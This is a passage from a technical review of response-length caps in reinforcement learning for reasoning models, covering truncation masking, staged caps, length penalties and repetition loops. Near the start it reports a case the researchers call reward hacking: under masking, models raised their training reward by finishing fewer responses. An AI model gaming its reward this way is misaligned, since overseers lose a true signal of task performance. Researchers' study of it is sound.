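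In the last row, the model's finished responses got better, but it finished fewer and fewer of them. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, where a model raises its training reward without doing the task better.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with PPO a year later when they masked truncated responses for both the language model and the critic. The Skywork result shows that the pattern also occurs in GRPO. The middle row fits the earlier calculation for a group of sixteen, where including truncated responses in the mean preserved some of the pressure to finish.

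He and colleagues emphasise the result in the final column, where the masked models were no more accurate than the unmasked one with 32K tokens available, even though masking was meant to protect long reasoning from a noisy penalty. The unmasked model also used far fewer tokens, and its accuracy improved further when training continued under a higher cap. He and colleagues therefore trained the released models without masking.

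He and colleagues suggest that masking may have brought no benefit because it left fewer responses to learn from. As the truncation rate rose in the fully masked run, each update used a smaller part of the batch. If they are right, masking reduced one kind of noise but increased another.

The result is also limited because three models with equal scores after the first stage might not improve at the same rate in the second, and AIME 2024 is so small that a moderate difference between the treatments could be hard to detect. The starting model matters too. It could already write long solutions and used more tokens than it needed. *DAPO*, where masking did raise the score, started from a base model that could not yet write long solutions.

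The DeepScaleR team took the opposite view in its next project, DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes code. The team raised the cap from 16K to 32K tokens and masked truncated responses to preserve long reasoning. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 54% to 58%. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a page from the same team, masking allows the model to work with 64K tokens after training with 32K.

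The Skywork test gives some reason to doubt this. Its models were trained with a limit of 8K tokens and then allowed 32K, a larger increase than DeepCoder's, and the one trained without masking did just as well. But code may behave differently from mathematics, and masking may matter more near the end of training, when a model has less excess length to remove.

### The case for a single stage

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a large language model of that name, rejects raising the cap in stages. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from example responses of up to 64K tokens. The report argues that stages with a shorter cap can make such a model "unlearn" how to produce long responses. Its average response gets shorter, its performance drops, and a final stage at 64K can't fully reverse these losses. In an experiment on a smaller model, training at 64K from the start gave better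 results than raising the cap step by step.

This appears to contradict the Skywork comparison, in which the staged run caught up completely. The most obvious difference is length. Skywork compared 8K followed by 16K with 16K throughout, and MiroMind compared 16K followed by 32K with 32K throughout. Neither tested whether a model recovers reasoning that needs 50,000 tokens. A short stage may do little harm if it mostly removes repetition and unnecessary checking, but a lot if the model already uses its long responses well.

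The time allowed for recovery could also matter. Skywork's staged run was still behind when the cap rose and took about 500 steps to catch up. A trainer who stopped after 200 steps would have seen what looked like a lasting loss. *GLM-4.5* calls the drop irreversible, but the experiment can show only that the model did not recover before it ended. The report also doesn't specify how truncated responses were scored in this comparison, and the Skywork results suggest that scoring them as failures would shorten responses more than masking them would.

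The argument in *GLM-4.5* applies to models that can already reason at length when reinforcement learning begins. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a model that began reinforcement learning with no previous exposure to reasoning traces, although its base model could handle a context of 256K tokens. A short first stage couldn't make such a model unlearn long reasoning, but it might prevent the model from discovering it. The comparisons above don't address that risk.

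Low caps may also make a model less able to explore. Song and colleagues trained DeepScaleR's starting model under six caps and tracked its entropy. With caps of 4K, 8K and 12K, entropy quickly fell to a low level, which they interpret as a loss of the ability to explore. With caps of 16K, 20K and 24K, it remained stable. Skywork's recipe included a term that kept entropy from falling too far, which may have made its 8K stage less prone to this problem.

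### What the jumps after a raised cap show

Responses usually get longer after the cap rises. In MiroMind's 7B run, the average length settled between 8K and 9K tokens under the 16K cap, then climbed past 13K under the 32K cap. One explanation is that the old cap kept responses shorter than the problems required. Another is that the model uses whatever length it is allowed, whether or not the extra tokens help.

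A cap can affect training even when the average response is well below it. If responses average 8,500 tokens and one in ten reaches a cap of 16K, the failing score still discourages those long responses and any style of reasoning that often runs to that length. The average can be low because the cap has been shaping the model for a thousand steps.

In the available figures, average length is not a roughly constant share of the cap, as it should be if models simply filled the available room. The figures for DAPO and for Light-R1, another open reasoning model, come from a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey gives DAPO's maximum as 16K, but DAPO's soft penalty begins at that length, so the table uses the full cap.

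| Run | Cap | Average length in training | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, first stage | 16K | 8K–9K | 50–56% |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, second stage | 32K | Over 13K | Over 40% |
| Light-R1 | 24K | About 9K | 38% |
| FastCuRL, third stage | 24K | 6K–7K | 25–29% |
| DAPO | 20K | About 5K | 25% |

These runs used different models and problems, so the spread is only weak evidence. Within MiroMind, doubling the cap raised the average by about half, which is less than the strong version of the expansion theory predicts.

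Li and colleagues don't make clear how this run treated truncated responses. They state a general rule of zero reward for any response over the limit, but their account of the 7B model mentions discarding such responses. If they masked them, the pressure on length in the first stage would have been weaker, and the later jump would be harder to attribute to removing that pressure.

The timing of a jump is more informative than its size. In the first batch after the change, the model is still the same, and the only responses that can differ are those that the old cap would have cut off. The average can therefore rise immediately by at most

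truncation rate × (new cap − old cap).

If 10% of responses are truncated, raising the cap from 16K to 32K can immediately add at most 1,600 tokens to the average length. An immediate rise from 8,500 to 13,000 would require a truncation rate of at least 28%, even if every truncated response then used all 32K. Any further growth must come from training under the new cap. The truncation rate just before the change and the average length just after it would show how much of the jump came from letting previously truncated responses run longer.

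After the 8K stage, the Skywork model was no more accurate than the starting model even when allowed 32K tokens, and its responses averaged only 5,400 tokens. The later gains came with further training. This counts against the idea that the 8K cap was merely cutting off responses that would have been correct, and against the idea that the model automatically uses whatever space it has.

The higher cap may instead change which responses training favours. A 12,000-token solution always scores 0 under the 8K cap but can score 1 under the 16K cap. If longer solutions to hard problems are correct more often than short ones, training under the higher cap will make them more common. A model could also lengthen its responses without any benefit, so it would be necessary to check whether the longer ones are correct more often on the same problems.

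Other changes often coincide with a new cap, which makes the jumps harder to interpret. DeepScaleR doubled the number of responses per prompt from eight to sixteen when it moved to 16K. Skywork's 7B and 32B models also went from sixteen to thirty-two at the start of their second stage. At the start of each stage, He and colleagues also removed the problems that the model had answered correctly every time in the previous stage. The remaining problems were harder on average, which would lengthen training responses even if the cap stayed the same.

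The DeepScaleR page gives a score of 43% at the end of the 16K stage but 38% at the start of the 24K stage. The DeepCoder page lists the results of the three stages as 33%, 38% and 43%, so the 43% given for the 16K stage is probably a mistake. If so, each rise in the cap preceded a gain of about five points, but no parallel run kept the old cap for the same number of steps.

The best way to separate the explanations would be to branch several runs from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training). One run would keep the old cap and the others would raise it by different amounts. All would use the same problems and number of responses per prompt. If the old cap was cutting responses short and the problems need about 12,000 tokens, runs with caps of 32K and 64K should settle at similar lengths. If responses grow to whatever length the cap allows, the 64K run should produce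 longer responses with no gain in accuracy.

Song and colleagues came close to this design. After three stages with caps of 8K, 16K and 24K, they continued from the same model with three different caps and compared average scores on five mathematics test sets:

| Cap in the fourth stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16K | 57.5% |
| 24K | 56.5% |
| 32K | 56.6% |

Lowering the cap to 16K gave the best score, 56.7%, compared with 55.6% at 24K and 53.5% at the original 8K. Responses had averaged between 6,000 and 7,000 tokens at the end of the 24K stage, so the model probably had enough room already. Song and colleagues think the lower cap removed repetitive reasoning that the longer stages had encouraged. A fifth stage with the same training settings didn't help.

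Changing other settings made a bigger difference than changing the cap. Song and colleagues repeated the fifth stage at 16K without the penalty for drifting from a reference model and with almost none of the term that rewards entropy, and the average score rose to 60.0%. Removing the entropy term completely raised it to 61.6%, their best result, though that run also trained for longer.

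## Tight caps used to make responses shorter

Skywork-OR1's 8K stage was meant to save computing time, but it also cut the average response by more than half without lowering the model's score. Other researchers have used caps specifically to shorten responses. They take a model that already reasons at length, set a cap far below its usual response length and give every truncated response a score of 0, so the cap acts as a length penalty.

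A correct response earns no extra reward for being far below the cap. Under a cap of 4,000 tokens, correct responses of 1,000 and 3,900 tokens both score 1, while a response that needs 4,100 scores 0. But a model can't control its length exactly, so a lower average makes overruns less likely. If the lengths of its responses to a problem follow a bell curve with an average of 3,500 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000, 31% would overrun the cap, compared with 2% if the average were 2,000. Finished responses should therefore settle some way below the cap, as average program size did in Crane and McPhee's runs.

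### Lowering the cap in steps

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models with GRPO on 2,470 past competition problems. A response scored 1 if it gave a correct final answer within the token cap and 0 otherwise. They tried several fixed caps and a schedule that lowered the cap from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, with a round of training at each. The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics test sets, where responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

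| Model | Before training | Cap of 4,000 | Cap of 2,000 | Cap lowered from 4,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 58.2%, 5,232 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 64.0%, 4,037 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 83.5%, 5,300 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its accuracy. It had been trained by imitation alone, so almost any reinforcement learning could still improve it, and that improvement may have hidden a loss of accuracy from the cap. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost two to four points.

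Lowering the cap in steps helped DeepScaleR, which scored 1.5 points higher than with a cap of 2,000 from the start and used slightly fewer tokens. Lowering it in steps didn't improve QwQ-32B's accuracy. The models trained this way also had three rounds of training instead of one, which could explain some of the benefit.

Two features of the experiment make the accuracy losses hard to interpret. The training prompt included the limit, so the instruction, as well as the reward, may have shortened responses. Hou and colleagues also selected the checkpoint from each run that had the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on AIME problems from two earlier years. A run that later lost much more accuracy would still appear in the table with a modest loss.

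The shorter responses mostly left out hesitation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, the smallest model used phrases of doubt and self-correction much less often per thousand tokens. It used phrases that signal checking slightly less often and phrases that signal calculation slightly more often. This fits the idea that a tight cap removes redundant text first. QwQ-32B's responses on AIME 2024 could be shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but shortening them past a certain point made accuracy drop sharply.

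The models often exceeded their training cap on hard problems when the test allowed longer responses. After training with a cap of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 7,574 on AIME 2024, nearly four times the cap. Hou and colleagues see this as evidence that the model can still think deeply about difficult problems. It may also be that the model never learned to be brief on them. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when all its rollouts overrun the cap, so only problems that the model sometimes solves within the cap directly push it to shorten its responses.

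The average also doesn't show how many responses were long. If 18% of them ran to the test limit of 32,768 tokens and the rest averaged 2,000, the average would be about the same.

### Blaming the optimisation instead of the cap

Researchers often responded to such accuracy losses by designing more elaborate length penalties. In *DLER*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead kept the simplest penalty, a score of 0 for any response over 4,000 tokens, and changed how the model learns from the scores. They argue that the losses came from the learning method rather than the penalty.

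GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' first change is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Under a tight cap, often only one or two rollouts in a group finish, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a single lucky finish a very large influence. If one of sixteen responses is correct, its advantage is +3.87, whereas each correct response in a group with eight correct ones gets +1. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which is the same for every group, reduces the ratio between these advantages from 3.9 to 1.9.

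In a test on the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with plain GRPO. When training divided by the batch's standard deviation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around 3 points higher at a similar response length.

They also raised the upper clipping bound, as DAPO does. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning. With the higher bound, training could keep reinforcing these words, and entropy rose after an initial drop instead of collapsing.

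The remaining problem was a weak learning signal. At the start of training, nearly half the prompts had sixteen rollouts that all scored 0, mostly because all sixteen exceeded the cap. Later, close to 40% of prompts had sixteen correct rollouts. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling to replace both kinds of prompts.

With all three changes, the 7B model's average length on five test sets fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, while its average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. The 1.5B model's average length fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.7%. Liu and colleagues then used the same recipe with three length penalties that were more complicated than the cap. These produced different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better. Training with the cap also took less compute, because generation stops at 4,000 tokens, while two of the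 alternatives need the complete response.

This is good evidence that the optimisation method matters a lot, but weaker evidence that the cap is harmless, because the cap caused much of the trouble the recipe fixes. The clearest examples are the prompts whose sixteen rollouts all scored zero, since a cap of 16,000 tokens would have let many of those rollouts finish.

Accuracy also didn't fully recover in a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 after training under a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to public training data that was too easy for the model. They regained the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. This raised the average response length from 2,735 tokens to 3,237, still far below the original 5,996.

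Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found larger losses on hard problems. In *Anti-Length Shift*, they reported that the 7B DLER model scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.1% for the model it started from, and 33.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 39.9%. Liu and colleagues had reported a slight gain on AIME 2024, from 55.4% to 55.6%. Neither result is decisive, because the AIME sets are small and Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. On the two easier sets that Wu and colleagues tested, the DLER model was at least as accurate as the original, so the doubt mainly concerns problems that need long reasoning.

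### Cutting only the extreme lengths

A fixed cap applies equally to a hard problem that needs 6,000 tokens and an easy one where the model rambles for 6,000. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two by training the finished DLER models for another 150 steps, with a cap of 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually got right and 4,000 for the rest. The 7B model's average response length fell by another 10%, but its AIME 2024 score dropped from 55.6% to 53.9%.

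Wu and colleagues developed a more selective method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, after noticing that models grow wordier on problems they have already mastered. This happened even on prompts where every rollout was correct, which give GRPO no direct signal to change the responses. They attribute this to training on hard problems, which makes words such as "however" and "wait" more likely on all problems, including easy ones that need no further checking.

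The method samples 32 rollouts for each prompt and leaves a group alone unless all of them are correct. If they are, it calculates a threshold:

T = mean length + 3 × standard deviation of length.

It cuts any response that exceeds T by at least 32 tokens and scores it again, which normally lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Suppose 31 correct responses average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and one correct response has 4,000. The mean for the whole group is 1,094 and the standard deviation is 558, so T is 2,767 and the long response loses its last 1,233 tokens. Its advantage becomes −5.57, and each of the others gets +0.18. The prompt now pushes the model away from the one very long response, whereas before it had no effect at all. (The method needs large groups. In a group of eight, as in Yang and colleagues' training, no length can be three standard deviations above the mean.)

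Restricting the rule to groups with only correct answers protects exploration on harder problems. If most attempts at a problem fail, a rare correct solution may well be the longest in its group, and cutting it would penalize the response that training should encourage. When Wu and colleagues applied the rule to every group in a test with a 1.5B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.2% to 47.8%, while average length hardly changed. Lower thresholds of one or two standard deviations made training collapse.

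The protection is incomplete, because the same model answers easy and hard problems. Truncation affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, but entropy still fell rapidly as words that open new lines of reasoning became more predictable. Wu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that restrains sudden changes to the tokens most responsible for this drop. Without the penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 47.9% and responses were longer.

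### The price of a 4K cap

Dynamic Outlier Truncation is used with an ordinary cap of 4K or 8K tokens, and that cap probably accounts for most of the shortening. The 1.5B model averaged 15,498 tokens on AIME 2024 before training. Training with the 8K cap and the rest of the recipe, but no outlier cuts, reduced the average to 6,879. Adding the cuts reduced it to 5,151, so about five sixths of the total reduction occurred without them.

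The two caps also allow a rare comparison, because the rest of the training recipe stays the same. The table shows accuracy and average response length on AIME 2024, again tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model size | Before training | 4K cap | 8K cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 | 52.2%, 5,151 |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 | 62.6%, 4,903 |
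| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 | 73.2%, 4,151 |

The 7B model trained with a 4K cap was nearly as accurate as the original model, but it scored nearly 8 points lower than the one trained with an 8K cap. Reinforcement learning raises accuracy while the cap lowers it, so a comparison with the starting model shows only the net effect. *ThinkPrune* and *DLER* mostly measure accuracy against the original model, so their results have the same problem. On MATH-500, the difference between the two caps was less than one point at every model size, so the tighter cap mainly lowers accuracy on hard problems.

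Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, reached a similar conclusion with an 8B model intended for robots. They trained it on a small mixed set of tasks with caps of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens. Truncated responses presumably earned nothing for correctness. The 4K cap substantially lowered performance on complex reasoning, and the 16K cap gave the best results with only moderately longer responses.

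The average response length fell under all three caps, but this can't be attributed to the caps alone because the reward also included a bonus for reaching a correct answer in fewer tokens. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to that bonus. They chose a 16K cap for the main training run and went no higher because they expected a much larger cap to weaken the bonus.

The Athena-Brain test compared the models after only 40 steps. Part of the damage might have been temporary, because accuracy under a 4,000-token cap in *DLER* took about 100 steps to start recovering. Wu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for more than 2,800 steps with each cap, and the gap between the 4K and 8K runs remained at the end.

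### Bunched under the cap, or well below it

These experiments provide much less information about how close finished responses come to the cap. *ThinkPrune*, *DLER* and the Athena-Brain report give only average lengths. Wu and colleagues also plot the distribution of lengths, but they use the plots to discuss tokens saved on easy and hard problems and don't say whether responses gather near the training cap.

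Average length during training can be especially misleading. In the Athena-Brain runs, the average stayed below each cap, but it could not have exceeded the cap because no recorded length can.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a cap of 3,072 tokens. Responses became shorter at first, and the truncation rate fell. With methods that keep entropy from collapsing, the average length later recovered slightly. Yang and colleagues treat length only as a sign of how the model generates text, not as evidence of better or worse reasoning.

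The initial fall in average length could have happened even if finished responses stayed the same length. If finished responses average 1,000 tokens throughout and the truncation rate drops from 10% to 2%, the overall average falls from 1,207 to 1,041. Plain GRPO raised average accuracy on five test sets from 17.8% to 30.3% in these runs, but no parallel run used a higher cap, so the limit's effect on accuracy is unknown.

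In *DLER*, the average response length during training depended on which prompts were in the batch. Without dynamic sampling, it levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap, but with dynamic sampling it dropped quickly and then climbed back towards 4,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the run without dynamic sampling had overfitted to easy prompts, while the other learned to use the full length allowed.

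At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Dynamic sampling removes prompts with sixteen correct rollouts, which have short responses, so the average length over the remaining prompts rises even if the model stays the same. Overfitting to the all-correct prompts is also hard to explain, since rollouts with equal scores change the model little or not at all. The climb towards 4,000 may therefore reflect a harder mix of problems, and doesn't establish that responses are piling up at the cap.

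Lengths on a fixed test set avoid this problem, and they vary greatly with difficulty. The 7B DLER model, trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens, averaged 1,634 tokens on the MATH test set (41% of the cap) and 3,230 on AIME 2024 (81%). Because the test allowed up to 32,000 tokens, the AIME average could come from many responses just below 4,000 tokens, or from many of about 2,000 and a few very long ones.

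Wu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two caps, one twice the other. If responses bunched just under the cap, doubling it should roughly double their length. For the 7B model, the average rose by 66% on AIME 2024 and by 28% on MATH-500, where it was only 1,293 tokens under the 8K cap. The contrast was larger for the 1.5B model, whose averages rose by 54% and 14%. This suggests that responses to easy problems mostly finish well below the cap, while responses to hard ones get longer when the cap is raised. The 32B model fits this pattern less well, because its average rose by nearly 60% on both sets.

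## What truncated responses contain, and when they teach nothing

A cap can also be so tight that the model has nothing to learn from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such a run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a cap of 256 tokens, the default in Hugging Face's tool, every response was cut off and failed the check because it was unfinished. In a later version with a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward, a combined score for correctness and format, reached 2.96 out of about 3. Some of the drop in truncation may have come from the model's learning, which could begin only once responses finished.

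When all the responses in a group hit the cap, their scores are equal and their advantages are 0, so the zero-score rule doesn't train the model to write less. A lower failing score wouldn't either, because the scores would still be equal.

If one response in a group of eight finishes with a correct answer, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a few finished responses are enough to start learning. If each response independently had a 90% chance of hitting the cap, 43% of groups would contain no finished response. At a 99% chance, 92% would contain none. In practice, truncation clusters on hard problems, so groups with no finished response appear at much lower truncation rates.

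These groups can also weaken the update from the rest of the batch. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained on batches of 48 prompts with sixteen responses each. If all sixteen responses score the same on 24 of those prompts, averaging the loss over all 48 makes the update half as large as averaging over the other 24. Khatri and colleagues found that leaving such prompts out of the average led to a higher final pass rate. Unlike DAPO's dynamic sampling, this doesn't replace the omitted prompts, so the batch gets smaller.

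### Telling a tight cap from a hard task

A flat reward looks the same whether the length cap is too low or the task is too hard. In an earlier run, Verma's model scored exactly 0 for 156 steps because it could never solve the problems. Verma recommends logging the share of groups whose responses all get the same score, split into all right and all wrong. The truncation rate then helps to identify the cause.

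A high share of such groups doesn't always prevent learning. On hard competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model earned no reward in 70% of steps. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

A lenient checker can make matters worse by treating a number in an unfinished response as its answer. In one of Verma's tests, a trained model's reasoning used up the limit of 512 tokens before it reached an answer, and the checker took a number from the working instead, which made the model look broken. Verma then raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, switched off the long reasoning and accepted only answers in a marked box. The model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training, a difference well within chance for 200 problems. If a checker like the first one supplied the rewards in training, truncated responses would get different scores by accident,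 and the model would learn from noise.

### Choosing a limit

Poli and colleagues' rule for genetic programming sets the size limit at the estimated size of the smallest solution plus 50% to 200%. Applied literally to Countdown, the rule would set the limit far too low. A bare answer such as (25 − 5) × 4 takes perhaps 20 tokens, so the cap would be 30 to 60 tokens. Even 256 tokens were too few, because the model had to show its working and did so at length.

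The rule suits genetic programming because runs normally start with small programs, and the search can reach a compact solution. A language model starts with an established style of writing, and a 20-token solution doesn't help if the model never produces one. The cap therefore has to fit the responses the model actually produces.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, chose a cap of 16K tokens because fewer than 10% of responses exceeded it at the start of training. The company MiniMax also used response lengths to decide when to raise the cap for a large reasoning model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its report on the model, describes raising the cap from 40K tokens to 80K in five steps. The signals for moving to the next step included that the longest 1% of responses were nearing the current limit and that the model's perplexity,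 a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, had settled.

Both methods count all responses, including those that would never have reached an answer. A closer equivalent of Poli and colleagues' rule would be to sample responses with a generous limit, measure the lengths of only the correct ones, and add a margin. If 95% of the correct responses finish within 6,000 tokens, a 50% margin gives a cap of 9,000. The sample would have to include hard problems, since their correct responses tend to be the longest.

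### Nearly finished or endless

Whether a higher cap helps depends on how much longer the truncated responses would have been. In Countdown, most of them probably needed only a few hundred more tokens. Nohara and colleagues found the opposite at much greater lengths.

Many versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were trained with different length penalties, then tested with a limit of 32K tokens and again with 64K. The truncation rates at the two limits were similar, so most responses that ran past 32K would also have run past 64K.

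The similar truncation rates at 32K and 64K tokens suggest a separate group of responses that rarely end at all. If the truncated responses were just the longer members of an ordinary distribution, far fewer would reach the higher limit. For example, suppose 10% of responses pass 32K tokens. If those had the same chance of ending in the next 32K as all responses had in the first, only 1% would pass 64K. The test covers only one small model, though, and larger models may behave differently.

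Nohara and colleagues wanted to explain why accuracy often peaks at an intermediate response length. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a length penalty, when they averaged over 12,000. Accuracy still fell at long lengths in the model they tested with the 64K limit, so they ruled out truncation as the main cause.

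The test shows that the 32K limit wasn't cutting off many responses that were about to succeed. But a response that never ends fails at either limit. If the models with the longest responses also produce more endless ones, the endless responses could still account for part of those models' lower accuracy.

Truncation could also affect the explanation that Nohara and colleagues prefer. They found that as responses got longer, the most common answer to a problem was correct more often, while more of the individual responses differed from it. A response with no answer presumably counts as different too, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from responses that never reached one.

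### Repetition loops

A response can become endless by repeating itself. Tan and colleagues found that roughly 10% of responses in their runs were abnormally long, and they blamed repetition. MiniMax also saw long, repetitive responses, especially on complex prompts. It found that searching for repeated text missed many of them because the repetition varied.

MiniMax used the model's token probabilities instead. Once a model enters a loop, each next token becomes almost certain. The system therefore stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99.

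This test is unlikely to raise a false alarm on normal text. Even if 99% of the tokens in normal text were that predictable, and independent of each other, the chance of 3,000 in a row would be about one in twelve trillion. The main risk is text that is legitimately predictable for a long stretch, such as a copy of a long file.

If a loop begins at token 10,000 under a cap of 80,000, the rule stops generation at about token 13,000 and saves about 67,000 useless tokens. The 128-token comparison in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* saves no generation time, and it would miss a loop with small variations.

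A response can also go on endlessly without repeating itself, if the model keeps trying new approaches to a problem it can't solve. Nohara and colleagues' truncation rates don't distinguish this from looping. The two may need different remedies, because stopping the model early loses almost nothing if it is looping but may lose a rare success if it is still trying new approaches.

### Training a model to finish

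Training can greatly reduce the number of responses that run on until they are cut off, even when it isn't aimed at length. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games that show the board as text. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens per turn. An invalid move wasted a turn but didn't end the game, and a response cut off before the model named a move presumably counted as an invalid move.

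They then tested the model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems, with three attempts at each of 3,100 problems and a limit of 32K tokens:

| | Before training | After training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate | 22.55% | 6.54% |
| Average length | About 12,100 tokens | About 7,700 tokens |
| Accuracy | 56.04% | 63.48% |

The average response became shorter almost entirely because fewer responses were truncated. If each truncated response counts as 32,768 tokens, the finished responses averaged about 6,100 tokens before training and 5,900 afterwards.

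The gain in accuracy may have the same source. The share of finished responses rose by 16 percentage points, and if just under half of the extra ones were correct, they would account for the whole 7.4-point gain. If no truncated response was correct, accuracy among finished responses fell from 72% to 68%, much as it fell in Skywork-OR1's first stage. Both percentages could be somewhat lower, because a truncated response still counted as correct if the checker could find a right answer in it.

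Results at shorter limits also suggest that many of the original model's long responses were making no progress toward a correct answer. Raising the limit from 8K to 16K tokens increased its accuracy by 10.1 points, but raising it from 16K to 32K added only 1.8, even though more than a fifth of responses still hit the higher limit.

The tight cap in the games can't be the only reason the model learned to finish its responses. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained the same model on mathematics and on code, where responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Truncation fell in both cases, and accuracy rose to 62.29% with mathematics training and 58.98% with code training. They don't claim to know why training on games helped more, and each result comes from a single training run.

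### Why failed responses can damage the end of the text

MiniMax's model broke down differently as its cap rose. Late in training at each cap, the ends of its responses became incoherent or garbled, and perplexity increased. Truncated responses stayed in the training data and normally scored at the bottom of their group because the reward included DAPO's length penalty.

MiniMax traced the problem to failed responses growing much faster than successful ones and often reaching the cap first. The tokens near the cap therefore came mostly from failures, which training was making less likely.

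Suppose a group has four correct responses of 20,000 tokens each and four wrong ones that run to a cap of 40,000. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, so the advantages balance across responses but not across tokens. Up to token 20,000, training pushes the probability of as many tokens up as down. The 80,000 tokens after that point all come from wrong responses, so training only pushes their probability down.

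Lowering the probability of a token raises the probability of the alternatives, whether or not they make sense. Where correct responses exist, they show which alternatives to favour. The last part of a long response may have no such examples, so repeated updates can presumably spread probability onto nonsense.

A higher cap makes the imbalance worse if only the failed responses get longer. The table compares the total push against tokens after the 20,000th with the total push in favour of the correct responses, first with every token weighted equally, as in DAPO, and then with every response weighted equally, as in plain GRPO.

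| Length of the wrong responses | Equal weight per token | Equal weight per response |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 80,000 tokens | 3.0 | 0.75 |

MiniMax used the probability test to stop loops early, which removes many of the late tokens. It also combined averaging losses within each response with normalizing by tokens, to reduce the extra weight of long failures, and tightened the limits on how far a single update could move the model. It made all three changes to the same run and doesn't report their separate effects, so the explanation is plausible but not tested in isolation.

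Giving long failures less weight can also cause problems. Nohara and colleagues gave each response equal weight when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not previously been trained in long reasoning. Training was unstable, and wrong responses became much longer than correct ones, which they interpret as a sign that long failures were penalized too weakly. The same weighting did not cause these problems in the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That model's responses to a given prompt varied much less in length, so the choice of weighting mattered less.

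Leaving out long responses didn't help either. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method that samples sixteen responses and trains only on the eight shortest. It should have made responses shorter, but on both models they tested, the average length rose above that of ordinary DAPO training without a length penalty. They suspect the model no longer learned from its long failures, which would also fit the rise in truncation that other researchers found with masking.

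### Making the model answer at the cap

A forced ending avoids having to score a response with no answer. When the model reaches its reasoning limit, the system adds a sentence telling it to stop, and the model writes an answer. The checker scores that answer as usual.

Khatri and colleagues used this method in most of their runs, with limits of 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. They added the text "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now", followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. They did this to keep response lengths from exploding, which they say harms stability and efficiency.

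With forced endings, a group in which every response overruns can still provide a learning signal. If three of eight forced answers are correct, those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Under the zero-score rule, all eight advantages would be 0. The signal favours reasoning that has produced a usable answer by the limit, but doesn't specifically favour reasoning that ends by itself.

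The incentive to finish is therefore weaker. Suppose responses that finish by themselves are correct 70% of the time. Under the zero-score rule, running over the limit lowers the reward by 0.7 on average. If forced answers are correct 50% of the time, it lowers the reward by only 0.2. If they are as accurate as the other responses, the model could use its full allowance on every problem without losing any reward.

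A response stuck in a loop has probably made little progress, so its forced answer will usually be wrong and its penalty will be almost as large as before. Forced endings can therefore separate responses that were close to an answer from those that weren't, which neither the zero-score rule nor masking does. They do this less reliably on questions where a guess has a good chance of being right. The model may also come to depend on being interrupted, and users would then need to interrupt it in the same way when they run it.

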